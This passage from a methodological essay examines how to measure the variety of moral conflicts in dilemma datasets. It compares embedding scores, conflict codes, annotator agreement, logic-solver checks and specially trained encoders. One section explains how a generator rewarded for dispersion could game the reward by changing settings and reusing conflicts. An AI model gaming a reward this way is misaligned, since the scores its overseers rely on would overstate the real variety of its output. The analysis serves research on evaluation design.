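A diversity score can also be computed on texts other than the dilemmas it is meant to support. In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected over 257,000 rules of behaviour and paired conflicting rules to produce 404,505 dilemmas. But they measured embedding dispersion on a separate group of scenarios, each written to illustrate a single value. The average distance between scenarios for the same value was 0.78 when the model writing them received a specific rule along with the value's name, and 0.71 when it received only the name.

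That increase is unsurprising. The scenarios for each value came from five different rules in the first condition and from one repeated label in the second, so the first should cover more topics. The result supports using rules to generate varied scenarios, but it is weak evidence of how many conflicts the 404,505 dilemmas contain.

Wu and colleagues also removed rules that were too similar to others, using a method that compares texts by their words and gives rare words more weight. This could delete one of two rules that differ only in "should" and "should not", although a dilemma generator needs such pairs. However, the filter removed only 1,502 of 259,111 rules, so it can't have done much damage.

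The researchers gave 10,998 dilemmas to 17 models, and the models were not unanimous on 65% of them. This is good evidence that many of the dilemmas are contestable, but it doesn't show that they are varied, because a hundred versions of one contestable dilemma would produce the same result.

### Scores and value counts side by side

Researchers rarely publish diversity scores next to a count of the values in the same dilemmas. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) does so for two sources of training data: a pool of 185 dilemmas that a language model extracted from four nineteenth-century novels, and a set of synthetic dilemmas that a model wrote without a literary source. A logic solver checked whether the two duties in each dilemma could both be fulfilled.

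The researchers compared 25 dilemmas from each source using three encoders: bge, a general text encoder; UniXcoder, an encoder designed for programming code; and Gemini. The table gives the Vendi Score for each encoder, the effective rank for bge, and the number of distinct value concepts.

| Source | Vendi, bge | Vendi, UniXcoder | Vendi, Gemini | Effective rank, bge | Value concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
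| Hugo | 3.79 | 7.02 | 2.75 | 22.40 | 16 |
| Dostoevsky | 3.89 | 6.67 | 2.71 | 22.02 | 20 |
| Austen | 3.51 | 6.29 | 2.39 | 22.53 | 24 |
| Melville | 4.41 | 6.62 | 3.10 | 22.71 | 25 |
| All four novels | 4.39 | 6.97 | 3.27 | 22.63 | 25 |
| Synthetic | 6.48 | 7.96 | 3.78 | 22.19 | 31 |

The synthetic dilemmas have a higher Vendi Score than the literary pool with all three encoders, and they also have more value concepts (31 versus 25), so the two measures agree here.

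Individual novels rank differently by Vendi Score than by number of value concepts. The dilemmas from Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* have a higher Vendi Score than those from Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* with every encoder, but fewer value concepts. Hugo's *Les Misérables* has the fewest concepts of the four novels, yet it also scores above Austen's with every encoder and highest of the four with UniXcoder. Hugo's scenes may vary more than Austen's, which would explain his novel's higher scores, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

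*Effective rank* gives a different result again. It is also the exponential of an entropy, but its usual definition uses the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how far the embeddings extend in each independent direction. The Vendi Score with cosine similarity uses the squares of these values, so a few dominant directions lower it much more. For example, a set with singular values of 3, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 2.6 and a Vendi Score of 1.8.

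The literary pool has a higher effective rank than the synthetic dilemmas with all three encoders, and Austen has a higher effective rank than Dostoevsky. But all the values lie between 21 and 24, and 25 dilemmas can't have an effective rank above 25, so there is little room for differences. The confidence intervals for the literary pool and the synthetic dilemmas overlap with every encoder, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two sources cover a similar number of semantic directions. A researcher who wanted to show that either source was more varied could still find a score that supports the claim.

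These comparisons are weak evidence about conflicts because the researchers drew only one small sample of 25 dilemmas per source. Counting value concepts is also different from counting conflicts. Three concepts, such as honesty, loyalty and safety, can form three different conflicts, while four concepts that each appear once form only two. Dostoevsky's dilemmas could therefore contain more conflicts than Austen's despite having fewer concepts. The table does show that the Vendi Score can rank sources differently from even a simple count of values.

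### How 1,000 dilemmas can be worth 95

Overcounting also makes results look more precise than they are. Suppose a set of 1,000 dilemmas consists of 50 conflicts, each in 20 settings, and a model's answers to different versions of the same conflict have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for near-identical texts in the previous section applies here too, because it depends on the correlation between answers and not on how similar the texts look. For estimating the model's average answer, the set is worth

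$$\frac{1000}{1 + (20-1) \times 0.5} \approx 95$$

independent dilemmas. If versions of the same conflict have a cosine of about 0.2, as in set A, a duplicate filter at 0.85 would leave all 1,000 in place.

A model might choose the more cautious option in 60% of these dilemmas. With 1,000 independent dilemmas, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, and we could be confident that the model leans towards caution. With 95 independent dilemmas, the margin is about 10 points, so the true figure could be close to 50%, which would mean the model has hardly any preference.

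Adding settings barely helps. With 200 settings per conflict, the set would grow to 10,000 dilemmas but still provide less information than 100 independent ones. Dividing the original 1,000 texts among 100 conflicts, with 10 settings each, would help much more, making them equivalent to about 182 independent dilemmas.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. All 1,000 dilemmas would count in full if the answers to different versions were uncorrelated, but the set would count as only 50 if the answers were always identical. The calculation also assumes that the researcher wants to generalise to other conflicts. Someone who cares only about these 50 doesn't need to treat them as a sample, and can use the 20 settings to measure the model's preference on each one more precisely.

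A researcher can estimate the correlation from the model's answers, but only after grouping the dilemmas by conflict. Clustering their embeddings is a poor substitute because it might put all the hospital dilemmas in one group and all the ship dilemmas in another, although each group contains many conflicts. If answers within each group were weakly correlated, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the dilemmas were nearly independent.

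### Why a generator can earn the reward by changing settings

The problem gets worse if someone trains a generator to write dilemmas and rewards it for dispersion. In the averaging model from earlier, where a third of each text expresses the trade-off, changing only the setting of a dilemma produces a distance of 0.8 from the original, while changing only the trade-off produces a distance of 0.2. Changing both produces a distance of 1, so the generator can get 80% of the maximum reward without inventing a new conflict.

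A new setting is also easier to write than a new conflict. Moving the nurse's story to a trawler mostly requires new nouns, whereas a new conflict needs facts that give each option a serious moral reason. Rewarding quality doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to reuse conflicts. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of old conflicts in new settings but only 60% of new conflicts in new settings, because some of the new ones have an obvious answer. The expected rewards are then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for reusing a conflict and 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 for writing a new one. These acceptance rates are made up, but they show how repeatedly moving one working dilemma to new settings can have a higher expected reward than writing new conflicts.

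The same incentive exists without training. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one whose dilemmas have the highest dispersion may just be choosing the prompt that produces the most varied settings. Training experiments with diversity rewards can help show whether a trained generator would learn to vary the settings too.

Fixing the value pair in each prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did, limits how far a generator can reuse a trade-off, but the reward still penalizes texts like those in set B. Once the generator has written about Ana and the owner's refusal, it gets almost no reward for writing about Ana and her promise, even if the prompt asks for a different pair of values. A generator that learned from this reward would avoid such close variants.

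## Can conflicts be coded and counted instead?

Embedding scores misreport the variety of conflicts because they compare whole texts, and most of a dilemma's text describes its setting. An alternative is to record only what makes up each conflict, in a *conflict code*, and compare the codes. This takes four steps: choosing the code's fields, filling them in for every dilemma, checking whether different coders agree, and computing how varied the codes are.

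### Choosing the fields

Every code needs the two opposed values. The other fields hold decisive details: who bears which harm, their relationship to the person deciding, whether anyone has given or refused consent, whether there is a promise, whether the person does the harm or lets it happen, and whether the harm is a means or a side effect. The code omits names, places, and any occupation that doesn't carry a duty.

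The table codes the six example texts. In each, one option saves lives, and that option is either reporting a friend or taking the boat. Every row except the one on who is at risk describes what counts against that option.

| Field | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value opposed to saving lives | loyalty | loyalty | loyalty | property | parental duty | promise-keeping |
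| Harm | lost career | lost career | lost career | lost use of boat | death | not stated |
| Who bears it | friend | friend | friend | owner | son | captain |
| Who is at risk otherwise | others | others and self | others | others | others | others |
| Consent | not stated | not stated | not stated | refused | not stated | not stated |
| Promise | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Act or omission | act | act | act | act | omission | act |
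| Means or side effect | unclear | unclear | unclear | means | side effect | neither |

The last row is the hardest to fill in. The lost career of the nurse's friend is a means of protecting her patients if they become safe because he no longer works there, but a side effect if they become safe because the hospital corrects the charts. The text supports both readings. In B3 the distinction hardly applies, because taking the boat is itself the breach of the promise. Coders therefore need an "unclear" option. Otherwise they would guess, and if their guesses differed, one conflict would be counted as two.

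### Filling in the fields

A language model can code thousands of dilemmas, and people can code a sample to check its coding. Both should follow the same instructions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave people and seven language models the same list of moral principles and told them to judge each scenario as written, without adding hypothetical facts. That instruction matters for dilemmas because one invented fact, such as a captain having changed his mind, can remove the conflict.

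Coders should see only the finished dilemma. Reusing the value pair from the generator's prompt as the code would save work, but it would miscode any text that poses a different conflict from the one the prompt asked for, as happened with the request about moving to the cloud in the previous section.

### How well do coders agree?

The highest agreement figures come from the easiest tasks. For *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), GPT-4o named the main value behind each option in 400 Reddit dilemmas, and two of the paper's authors accepted 92% of the 800 labels. But they had read the model's label and reasoning first, and accepting a plausible answer is easier than reaching the same one independently. In *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), one author agreed with GPT-4o in over 92% of cases, though the task was to judge whether generated dilemmas followed the rules for writing them. *Right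 Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that readers were good at recovering the value a piece of advice emphasised, but they only had to place it between two given values.

Agreement falls when coders choose from a longer list without seeing anyone else's answer. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), annotators read 1,000 Russian texts and chose the most prominent of ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The two people who labelled each text chose the same value 62.4% of the time, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Individual annotators agreed more often, 78.1% of the time, with a label that two language models had jointly selected.

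To code a conflict, a coder must assign a value to each side. If two coders agree on each side 62.4% of the time, and agreement on one side is independent of agreement on the other, they agree on the whole pair only 39% of the time.

Machidon and colleagues let coders choose several of ten principles for each scenario. They measured agreement by *Jaccard overlap*, the number of principles both coders chose divided by the number at least one chose. For everyday actions that might be wrong, the overlap was 0.42 between people, 0.69 between three leading language models, and 0.35 between people and models. Yet across the whole study, people agreed on the final verdict 88% of the time. So people often agree that an action is wrong but disagree about the reasons, which a conflict code has to record.

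Dilemmas with several values give similar results. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the values in each dilemma and compared its lists with those of a human, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. The overlap was about 0.53 in each case. For comparison, two lists of five values have an overlap of 0.43 if they share three values and 0.67 if they share four.

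Some fields are much easier to code than values. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) had three people label 100 dilemmas adapted from *DailyDilemmas*. The labelers' kappa was 0.92 for which option benefits the person described, but 0.71 for whether that person plays a good, bad or neutral role. Coders should therefore find it fairly easy to record who bears a harm. Consent and promises may be just as easy to code when the text states them, though these studies didn't test that.

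Agreement also varies between values. In a deliberately difficult spot check from *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), the kappa between human and model ratings was 0.41 for care, about 0.10 for loyalty and 0.00 for proportionality. An average over all values would hide the low agreement on loyalty, the value at stake throughout set A. Researchers should report agreement for each field and each value separately.

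### From codes to a number

The simplest score is the number of distinct codes. If we compare only the opposed values, set A has one code, set B has three, and the two sets together have four.

A plain count ignores balance. Entropy takes it into account. If $p_c$ is the share of dilemmas with code $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of codes. In the combined set, the loyalty code has a share of 1/2 and each of the other three has a share of 1/6. This gives H = 1.24 and an effective number of 3.46, slightly below four because half of the texts pose the same conflict.

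The Vendi Score can also take disparity into account. The formula stays the same, but the similarities are computed from codes instead of embeddings. If two texts have a similarity of 1 when their value pairs are identical and 0 otherwise, the Vendi Score equals $e^H$. Set A scores 1.00 and set B scores 3.00.

One could object that the conflicts in set B aren't completely different, because each has the value of saving lives on one side. A simple way to reflect this is to define similarity as the share of values that two pairs have in common:

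$$k(c_i, c_j) = \frac{\text{number of shared values}}{2}$$

Any two texts in set B then have a similarity of 0.5. The eigenvalues are 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167, their entropy is 0.868, and the score is $e^{0.868}$, or 2.38. Set A still scores 1.00. Either way, the codes rank the sets correctly, unlike the embedding scores.

Codes also reverse the result for the duplicate filter in the previous section, which kept all of set A and only one text from set B:

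| Selection | Distinct codes | Effective number | Vendi Score, shared value counts as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six texts | 4 | 3.46 | 2.62 |
| Filter at 0.85 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.58 |
| One text per conflict | 4 | 4.00 | 2.93 |

The filtered selection, which did well on the embedding scores, now has the lowest score in every column.

Coding errors can also inflate the count. Suppose a set consists of 1,000 versions of one conflict, and a labeller assigns each version one of the 45 possible pairs of ten values. The labeller picks the right pair 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 44 at random. The set will then appear to contain nearly all 45 conflicts, but the effective number will be only 3.5 because each wrong pair is rare. Real errors are less scattered, since coders mostly confuse related values, but the example is still a good reason to report the effective number next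 to the plain count.

### How fine should a code be?

Set B's two scores, 3.00 and 2.38, differ only because of a decision about whether conflicts with one value in common are partly the same. Every coding scheme involves decisions like this about its *grain*, meaning how much detail two dilemmas must share to count as the same conflict. The example texts contain anywhere from one to six conflicts, depending on the grain:

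| Two dilemmas are the same if they share ... | Set A | Set B | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| a choice between saving lives and some other duty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the same pair of values | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| every field in the first table | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| every field, and any professional duty | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The coarsest code puts a drowning son and a broken promise in the same category, which is too broad for most purposes. Using all the fields separates the deckhand's dilemma from the other two in set A because his own life is at risk. A field for professional duty then separates the nurse from the violinist.

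With enough fields, every dilemma gets its own code. Sixty values form 1,770 pairs, and adding six fields with three possible entries each gives about 1.3 million possible codes. If 1,000 dilemmas were assigned codes at random, probably no two would share one. The count would then be 1,000, the same as if the researcher had treated each text as its own category.

Value names cause the same problem if coders can make them up. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used a model to extract values from people's and language models' explanations of their moral judgements. The model produced 3,783 different expressions, including "emotional well-being of Michael" and "emotional well-being of your brother", which both contain details of the setting. The researchers clustered the expressions by their embeddings into 73 groups, and five annotators then revised these to 60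 values.

Four of the five annotators proposed the same final list, which is reassuring, but the initial clusters were barely separate. Their best silhouette score was 0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1 where scores near 0 mean that clusters overlap. The data did not determine the number of values, so another team might have stopped at 40 instead of 60. The final list also has separate entries for "care" and "compassion", so honesty against care and honesty against compassion would count as two conflicts.

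A hierarchy of values lets researchers code conflicts once and count them at several levels of detail. *D2VBench* groups its 158 value concepts into 16 themes, such as freedom and integrity, and the themes into three broad categories, so a coder who chooses a concept also chooses its theme and category. Researchers should code by concept and merge afterwards, because they can't recover a concept from its category.

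They should then report the number of conflicts at several grains. Set B has at least as many conflicts as set A at every grain in the table, so that comparison holds even though the counts change. If the order of two sets changed with the grain, anyone claiming that one was more varied would have to justify their choice of grain based on the purpose. Ranking a model's values requires many value pairs, while learning when a model will break a promise requires many finely coded conflicts about promises.

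*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) is a precedent for letting the purpose decide. It defined sameness separately for eight kinds of task that people give to chatbots. Under its definitions, two solutions to a maths problem are different if they use different strategies, two pieces of advice if they express different views, and two pieces of creative writing if they vary in elements such as plot, genre or setting.

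The researchers gave these definitions to language models and had them judge whether two responses were the same. Over 105 pairs of responses, the models' judgements correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view of eleven people, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary. The advantage disappeared for creative writing, where the models reached 0.67 to 0.87 and embedding distance 0.79. People also agreed least about creative writing, so a definition seems to help most when it is easy to apply.

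The creative-writing definition would be wrong for dilemmas, even though they are stories. It would count set A as three different texts because the settings differ, which suits a reader who wants three stories but not a researcher counting conflicts. A conflict code is in effect a ninth definition, written for that researcher.

### Checking for a conflict with a logic solver

Before counting a dilemma's code, we should check that the dilemma contains a conflict at all. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues automated this check for the dilemmas they took from novels and for their synthetic ones. A language model translated each dilemma into a premise P, which describes the situation, and two duties, $D_1$ and $D_2$. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then tested three conditions:

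1. $P \wedge D_1$ is satisfiable, so the person can fulfil the first duty.
2. $P \wedge D_2$ is satisfiable, so the person can fulfil the second duty.
3. $P \wedge D_1 \wedge D_2$ is unsatisfiable, so the person can't fulfil both.

For B3, the premise could be that rescuing the strangers requires taking the boat and that Ana's promise is binding. Ana has a duty to rescue them and a duty not to take the boat if the promise is binding. She can fulfil either duty but not both, so B3 passes the check. If the captain releases her, the premise changes because the promise is no longer binding. She can then take the boat without violating the second duty, so the dilemma fails the check, as it should.

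Of the 185 literary dilemmas, 156 passed (84%), as did 101 of the 130 synthetic ones in the first batch (78%). Of the 29 synthetic failures, 20 were dilemmas in which the person could fulfil both duties, and in seven of those the model had left the premise empty. Eight others failed because one duty was impossible to fulfil even on its own, and one failed because of a syntax error.

A pass shows that the encoded duties exclude each other, but the encoding may not represent the story accurately. The prompt for the literary dilemmas told the model to write the duties as opposites, X and not X, when the values logically conflict. Two such duties pass unless the premise already settles X. "Drink the tea" and "don't drink the tea" would pass, although nobody has a duty to do either.

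The worked example in that prompt contains a mistake. In its premise, a man has already stolen bread for a starving child. He can no longer fulfil the duty not to steal, so the example fails the second condition. Most of the malformed synthetic encodings have the same fault.

The check also can't show whether two conflicts differ. B1, B2 and B3 reduce to the same pattern, in which one duty requires taking the boat and the other forbids it. The texts in set A have this pattern too, with reporting in place of taking the boat. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point out that their encoding treats every duty as absolute and can't represent one outweighing another. Reducing the number of strangers from five to one would weaken Ana's reason to break her promise but leave the encoding unchanged.

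The solver is therefore useful for removing dilemmas before the count, but people still need to judge whether the remaining conflicts are serious. Tea-drinking, for example, would pass the solver, but annotators would presumably not rate it a serious conflict. For *RoleCDE* (2026), four annotators rated how clearly the values conflict in each of 7,957 groups of generated dilemmas. A group counted as a significant conflict only if all four gave it the highest rating. Agreement among the annotators was moderate.

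### Contested theories and shared blind spots

Value labels depend on a moral theory, and people disagree about moral theories. The ten principles that Machidon and colleagues used come from the philosopher Robert Audi, who built on Ross's prima facie duties. They include keeping promises, gratitude and beneficence, but not loyalty to friends or the duties of a parent. A coder with this list would have to label the loyalty in set A as something like gratitude, and might label both sides of B2 as beneficence.

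Schwartz's list gives a different result. It has one value for the welfare of people close to us, which includes loyalty, and another for the welfare of everyone. Set A and B2 would therefore have the same pair of values, because a friend and a son are both close to the person deciding. For a utilitarian, all six texts have welfare on both sides, so there is only one conflict to count.

This is a good reason to say which list produced a count, but counting can still be worthwhile. The detail fields depend much less on theory. A utilitarian and a follower of Ross can agree that Ana made a promise and that the boat's owner refused, even if they disagree about how much those facts matter. A researcher can record the facts once and then apply several lists of values. If one set has more conflicts than another on every list, the comparison doesn't depend on which theory is right. Going back to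 embeddings wouldn't avoid the problem, because whoever collected the encoder's training pairs would decide what counts as similar.

In practice, a model labeller may also overlook the same things as the model that wrote the dilemmas. When Machidon and colleagues asked which principles mattered in judging excuses for neglecting a duty, people chose promise-keeping most often (26.9% of their choices). The models chose it far less often, choosing harm, respect and justice instead. A generator with this tendency would write few conflicts like B3. A labeller with the same tendency might code the few that the generator did write as disrespect towards the captain, and nobody would notice that promises were missing.

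Checking one model's labels against another model's would give false reassurance. The leading models overlapped with one another almost twice as much as they did with people, so two models can agree and both be wrong.

Russo and colleagues found a related difference in how people and models explain their judgements of 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions of values but only 35.2% of the people's. Some of the gap is expected because the human explanations came from many commenters and the others from only ten models. Explaining a judgement is also a different task from labelling a dilemma, but a labeller that relied on the same few values would underestimate the variety of any set of dilemmas that people had written.

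A labeller could also respond to moral vocabulary instead of the situation. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a study of passages that use moral language to press a demand, found that many models label a passage as moralizing whenever it contains a word like "duty" or "right", even in a neutral description. Such a labeller would have trouble with set A, where nobody mentions loyalty.

Human annotators also miss moral content. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) looked at social-media posts in which models had found much more moral content than human annotators, and an independent expert sided with the models in most cases. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that the human label is correct when a model disagrees with it. The result doesn't show that models are better overall, because the study selected posts where the models had found more.

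A reasonable compromise is to have a model code the whole set and several people code a random sample without seeing the model's codes. A fixed list of values also makes omissions easier to find. With ten values, the researcher can put all 45 pairs in a grid and look for empty cells. If every cell for promise-keeping is empty, searching the dilemmas for the word "promised" will quickly show whether the generator never wrote about promises or the labeller missed them.

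## Can the distance between texts be made to follow the conflict?

Conflict codes need a fixed list of values, and two codes either match or don't, unless the researcher adds a rule for partial matches. A distance between texts needs neither the list nor the rule. It could place betraying a friend closer to betraying a sister than to stealing a boat, and the formulas for mean distance and the Vendi Score would work unchanged. To get a distance that follows the conflict, researchers can retrain the encoder, change the text they give it, or compare how language models process or answer the dilemmas.

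### Training an encoder on moral labels

An encoder represents whatever helps it match its training pairs, so an obvious change is to pair texts by moral content. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) did this in *Morality is Non-Binary*, using 35,000 tweets about subjects such as the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy. Annotators had labelled the tweets using a five-foundation version of Moral Foundations Theory, in which each foundation has a virtue and an opposing vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation.

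From these labels, Park and colleagues built 5,304 triples, each with a reference tweet, a tweet with the same labels and a tweet with different ones. If the reference was about harm and betrayal, the third tweet could be about the opposite virtues, care and loyalty, or about other foundations, such as cheating and purity. Training moved the first two tweets closer together and the third further away. For comparison, the researchers trained another encoder on the tweets without the labels.

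They tested the encoders in two ways. First, they sorted the words of a moral dictionary into ten clusters and measured *purity*, the share of words whose label is the most common one in their cluster. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict the labels of new tweets from their embeddings. They scored the classifier by macro F1, which weights every label equally and has a maximum of 100.

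| Encoder | Purity | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 0.56 | 39.4 |
| Trained without labels | 0.45 | 36.2 |
| Trained with labels | 0.71 | 56.7 |

The labels helped a lot, while training on the same kind of text without them made the encoder slightly worse.

The encoder trained with labels mostly separated virtues from vices, but each virtue was closer to its own vice than to any other vice. Tweets about fairness had an average cosine similarity of 0.35 with tweets about cheating and 0.25 with tweets about care, even though the researchers designed half of the training to push opposites apart. This closeness is partly desirable in a dilemma set, because keeping a promise and breaking one concern the same value. But the encoder would also place a friend who cheats his patients close to a friend who treats them fairly, and only the first gives the nurse in set A a reason to report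 him.

A more basic limitation is that the labels list a tweet's values without recording whether those values conflict. A tweet praising neighbours who rescued one another from a hurricane could have the labels "care" and "loyalty", and so could the nurse's story, in which she has to choose between the two.

Training on labels can also reintroduce the influence of topic. Tweets about care were unusually close to tweets about purity, and Park and colleagues found that both often contained the word "god", especially in tweets about hurricane relief. Tweets about betrayal and tweets about subversion shared the words "Obama" and "protest". If a value mostly occurs with one topic, an encoder can learn the topic and still match the labels.

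### Twins and distractors

One way to make the topic useless for matching is to train on stories that share it. *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience* (Sterner, Lascarides and Keller, 2026) used 20,000 five-sentence stories. For each story, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a longer version and then condensed it into a new five-sentence story with the same plot, called a *narrative twin*. It also wrote a distractor that changed the main event but kept the other events similar. In one story from the same collection, Bob hits Ricky on the head with a tennis ball, Ricky faints, and Bob gives him some water. If the twin and the distractor are also about tennis, recognising tennis doesn't help to tell them apart.

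Sterner and colleagues used the trained encoder to find the most important sentence in a story, choosing the one whose embedding was closest to that of the whole story. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.44 with people's choices, compared with 0.21 for a model trained to fill in missing words in the same texts and 0.50 between two groups of people. The encoder had evidently learned something about plots, but this test compares sentences within a story, not one story with another.

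The SemEval competition did compare stories. There, story-emb, an older encoder made by training e5 on different summaries of the same stories, agreed with the annotators on 63.25% of the test triples, compared with 66.75% for e5 itself. Hatzel and colleagues attribute the lower score to their use of story-emb in choosing the triples, which made the task unusually hard for it. The result therefore doesn't show whether this kind of training works.

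A moral version would need twins that differ more than Sterner and colleagues' twins, which are retellings of one story. A moral twin has to pose the same conflict in an unrelated setting. A2, about the deckhand, would work as a twin for A1, about the nurse. The distractor has to keep the nurse, the friend and the charts but change the conflict. For example, the nurse's best friend could ask to see his dying mother's medication charts, which the mother has asked the hospital to keep private.

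Such triples would put much more pressure on an encoder than ordinary training does. If $s^+$ is the cosine similarity between a text and its twin, and $s^-$ its similarity to the distractor, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau) + \exp(s^-/\tau)}$$

The loss is 14 when τ is 0.05 and the similarities are those assumed earlier (0.2 for the same trade-off in a new setting and 0.9 for a new trade-off in the same setting). It was 0.0006 in the earlier example of a question about borrowing a boat among 99 unrelated pairs. Training could reduce the loss of 14 only by moving the twin closer than the distractor.

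A grid of 45 value pairs and 100 settings would be a practical way to produce the triples. A language model could write one dilemma per cell, or 4,500 in total. Each dilemma would have 99 possible twins (the same values in other settings) and 44 possible distractors (other values in the same setting). Someone would have to check that each text poses the intended conflict. The grid would also need distractors that change only a decisive detail, such as a version of B1 in which the owner agrees. Otherwise the encoder could learn to recognise the values and ignore whether they still conflict.

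Using both twins and distractors matters because they correct different errors. Sterner and colleagues also tried training without twins. They embedded each story twice, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and used the two embeddings as the matching pair. The correlation with people's choices fell from 0.44 to 0.35. For dilemmas, this method could reduce undercounting, because the distractors would still push apart different conflicts in the same setting. But it could not reduce overcounting, because it could not teach an encoder that the nurse and the deckhand face the same conflict.

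The trained distance would also depend on which conflicts its creator treats as the same. If all dilemmas about loyalty and safety count as the same conflict, training will move a text about a friend who would lose his career closer to one about a friend who would lose his life. The creator still has to choose how finely to divide conflicts, and that choice is harder to see in an encoder's weights than in a list of codes.

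### Taking the setting out of the text

Changing the input takes less work than building a training set. For their SemEval competition entry, *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Tran and Dinh (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organisations with labels such as "Character_A" and "Location_1". They first used a program to identify which words referred to the same person, so that each character kept one label throughout a story. They then fine-tuned four encoders on the original stories and on the altered ones. The table gives the share of 400 test triples on which each encoder's answer matched the annotators'.

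| Encoder | Original names | Labels instead of names |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 66.50% | 69.25% |
| Multilingual MPNet | 66.25% | 63.00% |
| LaBSE | 60.50% | 59.75% |
| MiniLM | 61.25% | 58.00% |

Three of the four encoders got worse. Tran and Dinh emphasise the improvement for MPNet, their best encoder, but it amounts to only 11 triples. Removing names would help even less with the example sets, because set A contains no names and replacing "Ana" in set B would leave the boat and the flood.

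One could go further and replace every noun that belongs to the setting, but readers often need those nouns to understand what is at stake. If the trawler is removed and "faking safety checks" becomes "faking Object_1", nothing in the deckhand's story suggests that anyone could drown, and the reason for reporting the shipmate is lost.

Another option is to leave the text alone and subtract the unwanted part of the similarity afterwards. Hatzel and colleagues did this when choosing stories for the competition. They assumed that story-emb's similarity scores mix similarity of plot with ordinary sentence similarity, and removed some of the latter:

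$$\text{sim}_{\text{story}}(a,b) - \beta\,\text{sim}_{\text{sentence}}(a,b)^{\alpha}$$

They set β to 0.5 and α to 1.5 or 2. The exponent makes the correction strongest for texts that are very similar. With α at 2, the correction would subtract 0.02 from the similarity of two texts in set A and 0.405 from that of two texts in set B. This would put the sets in the right order only if the first encoder's similarity for set B exceeded that for set A by less than 0.385. The similarities assumed so far differ by 0.7. Subtraction can reduce the influence of the setting, but it can't add information about the conflict that the first encoder never represented.

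### Summarising the conflict before embedding it

A language model can also extract the relevant parts of a story and leave the rest out. For the embedding track of the competition, Tran and Dinh had OpenAI's o3-mini write down each story's theme, its main events and its outcome. They embedded these three texts and the full story, and combined the four vectors:

$$e = 0.5\,e_{\text{full}} + 0.1\,e_{\text{theme}} + 0.2\,e_{\text{plot}} + 0.2\,e_{\text{outcome}}$$

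On the development stories, this mix scored 72.5%, compared with 65% for the full text alone. But the researchers chose the weights on those same stories, so some of the gain may be luck. On the test stories, the system scored 68.75%, only two points above e5 without extraction. The score also depended on which model wrote the extracts. With the same encoder, GPT-4o-mini's extracts gave 62.9%.

Half of the weight still goes to the full text, which would be too much for counting conflicts. Suppose the three extracts were perfect, with a similarity of 1 for the same conflict and 0 for different conflicts, and suppose vectors of different kinds were at right angles. Two texts in set A would then have a combined similarity of 0.41 and two texts in set B would have 0.66, so the setting would still outweigh the conflict.

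Dilemmas also need different extracts, because most of them stop before the outcome. One vector could represent the reason for an option and another the reason against it. In set B, only the second vector would differ across the three texts, so a researcher could see which side of the conflict had changed.

The simplest version is to embed only an abstract summary. All three texts in set A could become "Someone can protect other people only by ruining a close friend." The texts in set B could become:

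- **B1:** "Someone can save several lives only by defying a property owner's refusal."
- **B2:** "Someone can save several lives only by letting her own child die."
- **B3:** "Someone can save several lives only by breaking a promise she made."

The summaries for set A are identical, so its Vendi Score is 1. In set B, the reason against the rescue now makes up 5 of 12 words, up from 5 of 18. In the averaging model from earlier, this lowers the similarity between two texts from 0.87 to 0.66 and raises the set's Vendi Score from 1.42 to 1.99. Set B now correctly scores higher than set A.

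A model that summarises each dilemma separately won't always use the same words for the same conflict. It might write "ruining a close friend" for the nurse and "exposing an old comrade" for the deckhand, which would bring back some of the overcounting. Telling the model to use a standard vocabulary would help, but the summary would then be close to a conflict code written as a sentence.

The summary can also lose or invent a decisive detail. The summaries above say "several lives" and leave out that Ana could rescue five people. If a prompt asks for the conflict in a text, a model might invent one even for the version of B1 in which the owner has agreed. Researchers should therefore first check whether a text contains a conflict, and compare a sample of summaries with the original texts, as they would check codes. The advantage of summaries over codes is that an encoder can treat "letting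 her own child die" and "letting her own brother die" as similar without anyone writing a rule about relatives.

### Measuring the setting separately

Variety of setting is sometimes useful. Someone who teaches research ethics may want the same dilemma set in a hospital, a law firm and an engineering company, so that students learn to recognise it anywhere. Susilo, Suominen and Haslum (2026) designed a score for this purpose in *Contextual Diversity Measure (CDM) for Controllable Story Generation in Large Language Models*. The score measures how much the setting varies while the roles and events stay the same.

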